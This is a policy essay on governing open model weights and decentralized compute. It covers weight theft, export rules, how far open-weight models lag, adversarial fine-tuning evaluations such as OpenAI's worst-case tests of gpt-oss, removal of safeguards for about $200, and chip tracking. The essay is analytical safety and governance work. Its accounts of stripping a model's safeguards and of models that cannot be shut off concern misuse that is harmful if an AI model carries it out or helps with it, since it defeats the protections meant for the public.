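An ordinary API gives some researchers too little access. Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager divided access into sampling a model's outputs, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and getting information about it, such as how the developer trained it. They found that too little access often limits research, but that the kind of access people need varies greatly between fields. Someone measuring bias in a model's answers may need only a large number of samples, while someone studying how the network arrives at an answer needs access to its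 internals. Some of AISI's own safety research requires the weights.

Developers could meet part of this demand without publishing weights, by giving approved researchers deeper access to models on the developers' own machines. The researchers would then depend on the company they are studying, which could refuse them access or change the model during an experiment. AISI says the benefits of open weights include private hosting, low cost and a model that its provider can't alter or retire.

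Kembery proposes "responsible access policies", a name he adapts from the responsible scaling policies in which AI companies set out their safety commitments. Such a policy would base the level of access to a model on evidence of how much each level helps people with good intentions and people with bad ones. In his examples, publishing a model's weights may be acceptable if the model helps defenders against cyberattacks as much as it helps attackers. Letting researchers fine-tune a model through an API might give them most of what they need without letting anyone clone the model and strip its safeguards. If a model is large, but attackers could easily rent enough computing power anonymously to retrain it, the developer should be more cautious about publishing it.

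Kembery says policymakers can't make meaningful decisions about access until they have at least rough estimates of both effects. This condition is hard to accept because developers publish new models every few months, whether or not anyone has made the estimates. He also doesn't say what the default should be in the meantime, or who would enforce it.

Özcan and colleagues, who work at a Brussels think tank, propose that by default developers should publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. But they say the main obstacle to any voluntary policy is that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. When they wrote in July 2025, Meta had just published the weights of its most advanced models without any public assessment against its own safety framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose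 AI, also voluntary, acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, so it concentrates on what they do beforehand.

### Theft and export

Structured access works only while the developer keeps the weights to itself. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, listed 38 ways to steal them, from bribing an employee to exploiting a flaw in the software that serves customers. They described five classes of attacker, from amateurs to states that give an operation top priority, and a security level to match each. They advised developers to keep fewer copies of the weights, let fewer people have access to them, and plan for dishonest insiders. They judged that no company could yet meet the highest level, and that reaching it would take years and the help of national security agencies.

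Some companies have since tightened their security. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a stricter standard that includes a limit on how fast data can leave the systems where it keeps the weights. The defense relies on the size of the file. Barnett's figure for a leading open-weight model was about one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, a thief could copy it in less than a day:

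8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁸ bits per second = 80,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours

At one megabit per second, the same theft would take about three months, which would give the company's security staff much longer to notice. Anthropic did not design the standard to stop the most capable state attackers.

Governments have their own reason to prevent the theft of model weights, because the thief could be a rival state. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a license to export the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. In May, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it.

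The rule exempted weights that anyone could already download, which was sensible because there is no point in licensing the export of something on a public website. Oddly, though, this meant the rule restricted companies that already had commercial reasons to guard their weights, and affected where they could run their own models abroad, but left companies free to publish their weights for anyone to download. American law also could not do much about the strongest open-weight models, which are now Chinese.

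In October 2026, China's government proposed its own controls, which would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software vulnerabilities, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The draft concerns specialized tools, but it would affect open-weight developers far more if officials applied it to general models that are also good at hacking.

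### How far behind open-weight models are

The value of guarding weights depends partly on what people can download instead. If the best downloadable model is three months behind the best closed one, someone who steals the closed model gets its capabilities about three months early. Defenders likewise have about three months before a new capability becomes available without its developer's safeguards.

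Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. He takes an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model scored 368.

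The figure grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so it depends on when it is measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. Across these releases, the gap has moved back and forth between about two and six months rather than steadily closing.

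Epoch AI gets a similar result with its own index, on which the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. General scores can hide larger gaps in the skills that matter for safety. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a gap of six to seven months in hacking in October 2026. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

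AISI ran more direct tests in the summer of 2026. One set had 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws and breaking codes. In the other, models tried to take over simulated company networks, one of which required 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model published in June, performed like a closed model from February on the short tasks and like one from the previous November on the networks, a lag of four to seven months. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of models released through most of 2025. The US government's testing center, CAISI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but found it well behind the best closed American models.

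| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General ability, best open-weight models | 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |

All these estimates could be too high or too low. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that uses 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones, probably because some developers train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they never released, which would also make the real gap longer. But AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models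 slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them, whereas a determined attacker would.

Freely available models can become more dangerous even if they stay equally far behind closed models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) concludes that the gap has broadly held while the hacking ability of freely available models has risen. In the spring, closed models had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded. By November, anyone could download a model that performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks, although neither model completed the hardest one.

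How defenders use the interval is therefore important, and some of them are slow. Software companies often publish a security fix before all their users have received it. Lee reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for a web browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. A six-month lead does little for defenders if attackers can use the fixes to find the vulnerabilities.

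Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher who works on open language models, reconsidered his earlier position on open models and cyber risks after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he describes the wave as the moment AI's cyber risks began to materialize. He also takes reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system was working, because more people were patching software than before.

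### Testing a model before release

Nobody can undo the release of weights, so the developer's last chance to find a problem is before it publishes them. For years, developers mostly tested open-weight models by asking them for dangerous help and counting how often they refused. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this measures only the model as released, which an attacker can modify. Wallace and colleagues tried to make OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before OpenAI published it in August 2025.

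OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker and using OpenAI's own training methods, they produced one version that almost never refused a request and others with extra training in biology or hacking. They compared these versions with existing open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the risk level at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

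The extra training raised the biology scores considerably, partly because the model had stopped refusing to answer, but the model beat o3 on only one of four internal tests, by one point. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with web search. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

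The training barely affected the model's hacking ability. The model practiced on 264 security puzzles, but its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. Neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or managing time badly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional-level ones. Someone searching for flaws in code on a private computer might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system could not.

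OpenAI based its decision to publish the weights on two questions, set out in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to the High level in biology, chemistry or hacking, and an internal safety group concluded that an attacker could not. The second was whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. OpenAI found that on most tests another open-weight model already scored about as well.

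This is a much better test than counting refusals, but its second answer is more reliable than its first. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models any extra training, so they probably understated what people could already do with them. That makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, which strengthens the second answer. The first answer is weaker because a more patient attacker might have gone further. The training sets were small, the supporting software was simple, and nobody tried to put back the hazardous biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI was also judging its own product, and most of the biology tests used harmless stand-ins for the steps that matter.

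Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that judging a release by its marginal uplift, meaning how much it adds to what is already available, can lead to a series of releases that each add little but together reach a dangerous level. They conclude that developers should also consider absolute risk.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro a year later shows how this could happen. The company said that it aimed not to publish weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it removed hacking-related material from the model's training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's internal test of exploiting real software flaws:

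| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot met its own standard, because DeepSeek's model already did better and the best closed models were further ahead. But the cuts removed only 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the new model would otherwise have gained on K3, or about a sixth. The released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. If Moonshot and DeepSeek each compare themselves with the other, both can pass the test every time while their models become more capable. The 81 percent figure also describes the model as Moonshot trained it, and a user with suitable data could train it further.

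The more recent *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) goes further, treating tests on maliciously fine-tuned versions as necessary before any open-weight release. It also calls for developers to cover other alterations, such as merging two models or editing the weights directly. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it remains unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst behavior under realistic tampering. Özcan and colleagues also cite evidence that ordinary fine-tuning, done with no harmful intent, can weaken a model's safeguards without the user noticing.

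A developer can learn something about a model's risks by opening access gradually. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends offering limited access first, watching for unexpected uses, and changing the plan if necessary. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API for only twelve days before publishing the weights, and it had announced the deadline for publishing them at the start. AISI's results on the model appeared about a month after the weights were published. A staged release protects people only if the developer is willing to cancel the last stage, which is harder to do after promising a date.

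### Architectures and training methods

A developer that withholds its model's weights may still publish enough information for others to build a similar model. In August 2019, while OpenAI was withholding the largest version of GPT-2, two computer scientists at Brown University released a model of about the same size, which they had built using OpenAI's published description. OpenAI released its own version three months later.

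Leading companies have since become more secretive. Google's researchers had published the transformer, and their competitors built an industry on it. But when OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or the details of its architecture and training, citing both competition and safety. Such trade secrecy costs governments nothing and slows the spread of methods, which is useful to anyone worried about falling compute requirements.

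Trade secrecy has limits as a safety policy. Trade-secret law punishes theft, but it allows a rival to discover the same method independently. It doesn't cover the general skills researchers take to new jobs, and California, where many leading AI companies are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A rival can also learn from a model's answers through distillation, without seeing its weights or code. Above all, a company keeps secrets only as long as doing so is profitable. It may publish a dangerous method to attract researchers, and it may hide a safety problem that outsiders ought to know about.

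Open-weight releases weaken secrecy further. Weights are useless without the design of the network they belong to, so anyone who publishes a usable model also publishes its architecture. The training method can stay private. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the model is Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power spent on later training, but describes the systems behind that training only in outline.

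Publication norms are meant to slow the spread of methods. Under such a norm, researchers would consider misuse before publishing, and might delay a paper, leave out details or share it only with trusted colleagues. Biologists and computer security researchers have similar customs. Security researchers who find a flaw usually stay silent until the software company has fixed it. An efficient training method can't be fixed in this way, so a delay only postpones the problem. A voluntary norm also fails as soon as one capable group ignores it, and the GPT-2 case suggests that this can happen within a few months.

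In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI went much further and proposed an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to prevent anyone from building superintelligent AI before it is safe. The agreement would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to verify compliance. It would also prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. It would rely on legal bans and several methods of inspection.

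The ban on algorithmic research follows from the cap on training compute. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute a given capability requires, so a cap that keeps a capability out of reach today will fail within a few years unless governments keep lowering it or stop the algorithms from improving. Lowering the cap indefinitely would eventually bring ordinary computers under the agreement. Making a fixed cap last therefore requires restricting algorithmic research, however unattractive that is.

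A ban faces serious objections. A new method may fit on a page, so inspectors would have to find out what people are thinking about, which is harder than finding a data center. Efficiency research threatens the cap, but it also makes harmless AI cheaper and saves electricity. Some safety research requires people to study and improve capable systems, so officials would have to separate it from banned research, and researchers dispute where that line falls. In the United States, a ban would also face a constitutional challenge, since a federal appeals court held in Junger v. Daley (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

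Governments have restricted ideas before, most thoroughly with nuclear weapons, with mixed results. In 1979 the US government persuaded a court to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case within months because similar information had appeared elsewhere. Controls on nuclear weapons remained effective after the information became public because a bomb also requires rare material that governments can guard. For AI, the equivalent material is compute, so governments have the least need to control methods while large data centers remain essential. Once those data centers are no longer essential, governments would have more need to control methods, but such control would also be least likely to work.

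Kembery recognizes that publishing a highly efficient architecture may be irreversible. Although he includes architectures among the things to govern, his access policies deal almost entirely with models, and he proposes little that a government could do about architectures.

### The argument from fair access

Restricting weights or research also raises a question of justice, because it leaves powerful technology with whoever already has it. The philosopher Iason Gabriel has applied the ideas of John Rawls to AI. Rawls held that a just society gives its members fair equality of opportunity, so that people with similar talent and motivation have similar prospects whatever their background. Kembery uses this principle to argue for openness, presenting the argument as one Gabriel might make. In this argument, a just society should prefer small and open-weight models because they let individuals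 and poorer organizations build things that would otherwise depend on a few rich companies.

Supporters of open models often make a similar case when they speak of "democratising" AI. In 2023, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues identified four meanings of the word: letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, sharing its profits more widely, and giving more people influence over decisions about it. Publishing weights serves the first two most directly.

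Kembery replies that the word has a good reputation because of the last meaning. We value democracy as a way for a group to make decisions, which is different from handing out tools. A company could give everyone a model against the public's wishes, and a democratic public could vote to restrict a model, perhaps to protect its elections.

He then questions how far the benefits would spread. As of 2022, only about 60 percent of the world's population had internet access, and perhaps 28 million people were software developers. Studies describe open-source communities as mostly white, male and university-educated. People can benefit from a drug discovered with AI without being able to run the model, and they can be harmed by a model they have never used. Some harms, such as scams, may fall hardest on people with little power. A follower of Rawls could therefore choose to leave advanced AI in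 trusted hands and share the gains through taxes and a basic income.

The point about democracy is correct, but it also applies to closed models. When a company keeps its weights private, its managers make that decision, usually without a public vote. If legitimacy comes from collective decisions, a company needs some public process to claim it, whether it publishes its weights or withholds them.

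The figures on developers are less persuasive. A hospital or a local software company can cheaply run an open-weight model for thousands of people who don't write code. On tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI paid an average of $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Taxation is also a weak substitute for people outside the countries where the leading companies are based. Kenya's government can't tax the profits of a San Francisco laboratory to fund a basic income for its citizens, but a Kenyan company can download an open-weight model today and keep using it if the laboratory later changes its terms.

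Kembery wants more people to be able to build models wherever that is safe, and he asks that decisions about access involve people without internet connections or programming skills. These people would share the risks of a published model but might see few of its benefits, so their interests may conflict with those of the developers who usually argue for openness.

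## Governing compute outside large data centers

Someone who has downloaded a model still needs hardware to run or retrain it. Kembery's second target, decentralized compute, is hardware that people can use anonymously or beyond the reach of regulation. Four different things fit that description, and a rule written for one may not cover the others.

| | Who supplies the chips | What a regulator can't easily see |
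|---|---|---|
| Marketplaces | Many owners, who rent them out through one platform | Who the customers are |
| Training over the internet | Many owners, who pool them to train one model | The size of the whole run, since no single site is large |
| Personal hardware | The user | Almost everything |
| Cloud compute rented from abroad | A large data center in another country | Whether a customer is one that could not legally buy the chips |

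### What the term covers

Akash, the marketplace Kembery discusses most, lets people with spare chips rent them to strangers. Gensyn offers a similar service and adds automatic payment to suppliers over a blockchain. Such companies advertise lower prices and more choice than the big cloud providers, and Akash argues that people want to run open models without asking anyone's permission. By 2024 the Akash team had trained at least one language model on the network. But it was tiny, and chips in different buildings work together poorly.

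Personal hardware matters more for running models than for training them. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025) describes two techniques that have made it easier to run models locally. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model takes up less memory. A mixture-of-experts design uses only part of the network for each word, which reduces the computation needed. The open-weight models that lag least behind the best closed ones are about a terabyte in size and need servers, so the paper's estimate that local models are only a few months behind is too generous. A laptop runs a much smaller model, often one that its developer fine-tuned on a larger model's answers. But some specialized models are small to begin with, such as Evo, which generates DNA sequences, has 7 billion parameters and runs on a high-end desktop computer.

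Cloud compute rented from abroad doesn't quite fit the word "decentralized", since the chips sit in large buildings that anyone can find, but the regulator can't see who the customer is. A company barred from importing advanced chips can rent the same chips in a neighboring country. For this reason, governments competing over AI worry about this kind of decentralized compute the most.

A company that trains one model across several of its own data centers presents a different problem. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this "distributed" training and reserves "decentralised" for runs in which a community supplies the chips and nobody has overall control. Many other writers use the words interchangeably, which confuses the policy debate.

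Companies link their data centers mainly because they can't get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. Each site would still draw at least 300 megawatts, so a regulator could find it. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz similarly argue that only around a dozen companies own enough compute for a frontier model, however many buildings they spread it over, and that connecting the buildings takes construction work that is hard to hide.

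### How people train a model over the internet

Large training runs commonly use data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works through a different part of the data. The group calculates how the weights should change, exchanges its result with the others, and applies the average before continuing. Inside a data center, chips can exchange updates several times a second, but home connections are far too slow for that.

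Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through an example with DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. If each parameter takes 32 bits, and each computer has to send and receive a full set, one exchange takes:

2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10⁶ bits per second) ≈ 716,000 seconds ≈ 8 days

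DeepSeek's training involved about 235,000 updates, so the whole run would take roughly 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges much less frequent. Each computer updates its own copy of the model many times, up to 500 in the original experiments, without contacting the others. The computers then average the changes they have made since the last exchange, apply the average to every copy, and begin again. In the DeepSeek example, 500 steps between exchanges would reduce the number of exchanges from 235,000 to 470. At eight days each, the exchanges would still take more than ten years, so developers also compress what they send. Using 4 bits per parameter instead of 32 would cut the time to about sixteen months.

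The savings reduce performance somewhat, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Training with eight copies instead of one has about the same effect as cutting compute by a third. Epoch AI extrapolates that a run with 10,000 copies would need about six times as much compute as an ordinary run to get the same result. Few home computers could hold a copy of a very large model, so the company Pluralis Research splits the model among many machines. Contributors' machines also differ in speed, drop out without warning and can't simply be trusted, although Epoch AI expects engineers to overcome these problems.

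### How large internet training has become

In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on chips on several continents. The machines worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, and INTELLECT-1 learned from a trillion tokens:

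6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP

Covenant AI's Covenant-72B, which was still in training when Epoch AI published its review in December 2025, has 72 billion parameters and took about eight times as much compute. On Epoch AI's capability index, it would score about as well as a conventional model trained with a similar amount of compute, so the performance penalty from decentralized training seems modest at this scale.

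| | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² |
| GPT-3, trained conventionally in 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4, trained conventionally in 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ |

In late 2025 the largest internet runs used about a thousand times less compute than the largest conventional ones. They had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year, while frontier runs were growing about 5 times a year. If both rates held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year:

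years to close the gap = ln(1,000) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5

Epoch AI, using less rounded figures, gets five and a half years, which would be mid-2031. It doubts that the growth can last that long, because the networks would need an enormous number of chips.

Earlier projects give some idea of how many chips training runs over the internet might attract. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A network of that size could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, although Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation is very different from AI training. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion worth of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that internet runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that growth could continue at its current pace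 for another three to six years. But at the current pace of 20 times a year, runs would become 50 times larger in about 1.3 years and 5,000 times larger in 2.8, so if the first estimate is right, growth would have to slow sooner than the second suggests.

Epoch AI expects no training run over the internet to reach the frontier this decade. For a regulator, however, a fixed compute threshold may be a more useful comparison than the frontier. Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, used about a twentieth of the compute at which the EU's extra duties begin, so one more year of growth at the recent rate would take an internet run to that level. Better algorithms also reduce the compute a capability requires, so internet training could reproduce a dangerous capability that leading models reached earlier, even while remaining far behind them.

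For now, training a model from scratch over the internet gives a malicious person very little, because anyone can already download a model trained with far more compute than Covenant-72B. Kryś and colleagues suggest that internet training would matter much more if companies stopped publishing model weights.

People are more likely to use decentralized compute to improve a downloaded model. In reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that produces reasoning models, much of the work is generating attempted solutions, which separate machines can do without constant contact. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 contributing machines to generate solutions and retrain an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The resulting model seems to have performed worse than the original, but nobody knows whether the decentralized method caused this. Heim and Pilz's reassurance about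 detection is also weakest for reinforcement learning, which may not need the large sites and fiber links that make other distributed training easy to find.

A model that runs on a true peer-to-peer network could also be impossible to switch off, because the network reorganizes itself when a machine fails and no person or company can stop it. Kembery gives the example of a Google DeepMind design in which a government might have to act against 256 separate operators. As of mid-2025, no training system was fully decentralized, although Prime Intellect aimed to build one. The leading projects belonged to startups that had together raised around $145 million in venture capital. These companies have offices, investors and bank accounts, so a government that wanted to regulate them would at least know whom to contact.

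### Identifying the customer

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed "know your customer" rules for companies that rent out compute, similar to the rules that require banks to check who their customers are. In Ansari's description, a provider would verify the identity of anyone renting on a large scale, including the people who ultimately own a corporate customer, and ask what the compute was for. It would also count the chip-hours each customer used and raise a warning as the total approached a legal threshold. It could do all this without looking at the customer's data or code.

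Counting chip-hours is a good way to notice large training runs. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its top speed, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 28 million chip-hours

Few customers rent on that scale, so the checks would burden large cloud companies and their largest clients but not students or small businesses. Because they apply only to large rentals, the checks would also miss misuse that needs little compute. *AI Goes Off the Grid* cites researchers who removed nearly all the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that is fewer than 100 chip-hours, which would not stand out in any provider's records.

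Each provider also sees only what a customer rents from it, and no provider sees what people do on their own machines. Heim and Pilz suggest that governments could organize information-sharing among providers. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), Egan and her colleagues warned that work on customer identification was moving too slowly given the risk.

Until it was revoked, Executive Order 14110 required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The US government has since reintroduced customer checks through export law. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, began reviewing license applications for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. A Chinese buyer must vet its own customers so that barred organizations can't use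 the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that the exporter must send BIS a description of those checks and a list of certain remote users. But the buyer's own staff do the checks, in a country where American officials have little power to inspect the records.

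### Usage tiers for marketplaces

Kembery doubts that a marketplace built on anonymity would adopt such checks voluntarily, and suspects that customers would leave one that did. He proposes a compromise modeled on websites that let anyone read but require an account to post. People could rent compute up to a set limit with only an account. Above that limit, they would have to give personal information or say what they were using the compute for. Governments could shut down marketplaces that refused, as they do with online drug markets.

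The tiers would exempt small users and put the paperwork on heavy users and the platform. They work only if the marketplace can tell when several accounts belong to one person, which is hard for a service that collects no names. A verified name is also more useful than an unchecked statement of purpose, because investigators can use it to find someone after a crime.

Kembery acknowledges that the scheme fails if dangerous capabilities need little compute. In that case, he would consider monitoring that protects users' privacy, limits on the number of marketplaces or chips, and chips that track their own workloads. He wants strong evidence of danger before a government takes any of these steps, partly because large AI companies would benefit from rules that hurt small competitors.

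Removing a model's safeguards can cost about $200, which suggests that this failure has already happened for one kind of misuse. A limit low enough to catch a job that small would require identification from almost everyone who trains a model on the platform. The tiers make more sense as protection against larger projects, such as adding substantial new skills to a downloaded model.

### Tracking the chips

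A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is. A government could use it to see when someone had accumulated a large stock, regardless of which company rented the chips out or what names its customers used. Manufacturers, resellers and owners would bear the burden, which would depend on how small a collection they had to register. The agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which would include many university laboratories. Chips sold before the registry began would also be difficult to register, and including consumer graphics cards would extend it to millions of people who only use them to play games.

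In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) modeled distributed training and found that it could exceed existing compute thresholds at extra cost. He therefore recommends tracking chips and requiring owners to register clusters with memory above a set limit.

Location checks would help to keep a registry accurate. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,000 kilometers:

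10 ms ÷ 2 × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km

A location check could reveal that someone had smuggled a chip from Malaysia to China, but not that a Chinese company was renting a chip that had stayed in Malaysia. Location checks therefore have to be used alongside customer identification.

Chips could also count the operations they perform. The H100 already has operation counters, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them weak against tampering. Secure meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If a government began now, they would be in general use between about 2032 and 2034, when today's capabilities will probably require much less compute.

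Measuring electricity use is possible today, but it helps only with large facilities. Power use alone doesn't show whether a facility is training AI or running a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise false alarms.

| Instrument | What it can reveal | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Who rents large amounts from one provider | Cloud companies and their biggest customers |
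| Usage tiers | Who rents heavily on a marketplace | The marketplace and its heavy users |
| Chip registry | Who owns large stocks of chips | Manufacturers, resellers and owners |
| Location checks | Whether a chip has left its permitted area | Manufacturers and owners |
| On-chip metering | How much computing a chip has done | Chip designers, then every owner of a new chip |

None of these would reveal much about a person running a model at home. For personal hardware, *AI Goes Off the Grid* recommends labels that identify AI-generated content, software environments with adjustable safety settings, and legal protection for developers who act responsibly. These measures would help people who want to use local models safely, but someone planning a crime could ignore them.

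### The American rule on renting chips

Until November 2026, American export controls mostly covered physical chips, not remote access to them. BIS decided in 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not an export and confirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In May 2026 BIS confirmed that sellers needed a license to ship advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, but those companies could still rent the same chips from someone else.

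Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centers in Southeast Asia. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that US authorities are investigating whether it also diverted Nvidia chips to China.

The new rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to certain foreign companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. The requirement also applies if a data center starts serving such customers later, even if its operator had no part in the original sale. Overseas data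 centers that serve these customers must identify the end users.

BIS defines "significant" as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips

The rule counts linked data centers together. If one customer ran all 760 chips at 40 percent of their top speed, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take a little over a year, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years. The limit therefore rules out frontier training at a single unlicensed site but leaves plenty of compute for inference and fine-tuning.

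The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Some American-owned buyers are exempt. The rule burdens data center operators and chip sellers, who must investigate their customers' ownership, and local businesses that have nothing to do with China. Data centers already serving the affected companies have 90 days to get a license, and the public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027.

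Enforcement will be difficult because the license requirement depends on what the exporter knows, and a customer's real owner may be hard to identify. Morrison Foerster also calls BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, understandably given the position BIS took in 2009. Congress could strengthen the policy. The House has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, and senators have proposed that the Commerce Department track AI chips.

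The rule is the most developed attempt so far to control compute that escaped earlier regulation, but it serves Buchanan's goal of limiting a rival state more than Kembery's goal of preventing severe harm. It doesn't cover an American extremist who rents a few chips anonymously. It also formally deletes the Biden administration's export category for model weights, so the US government extended its control over compute while dropping a control on Kembery's first target.

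### Privacy and the people who use these markets

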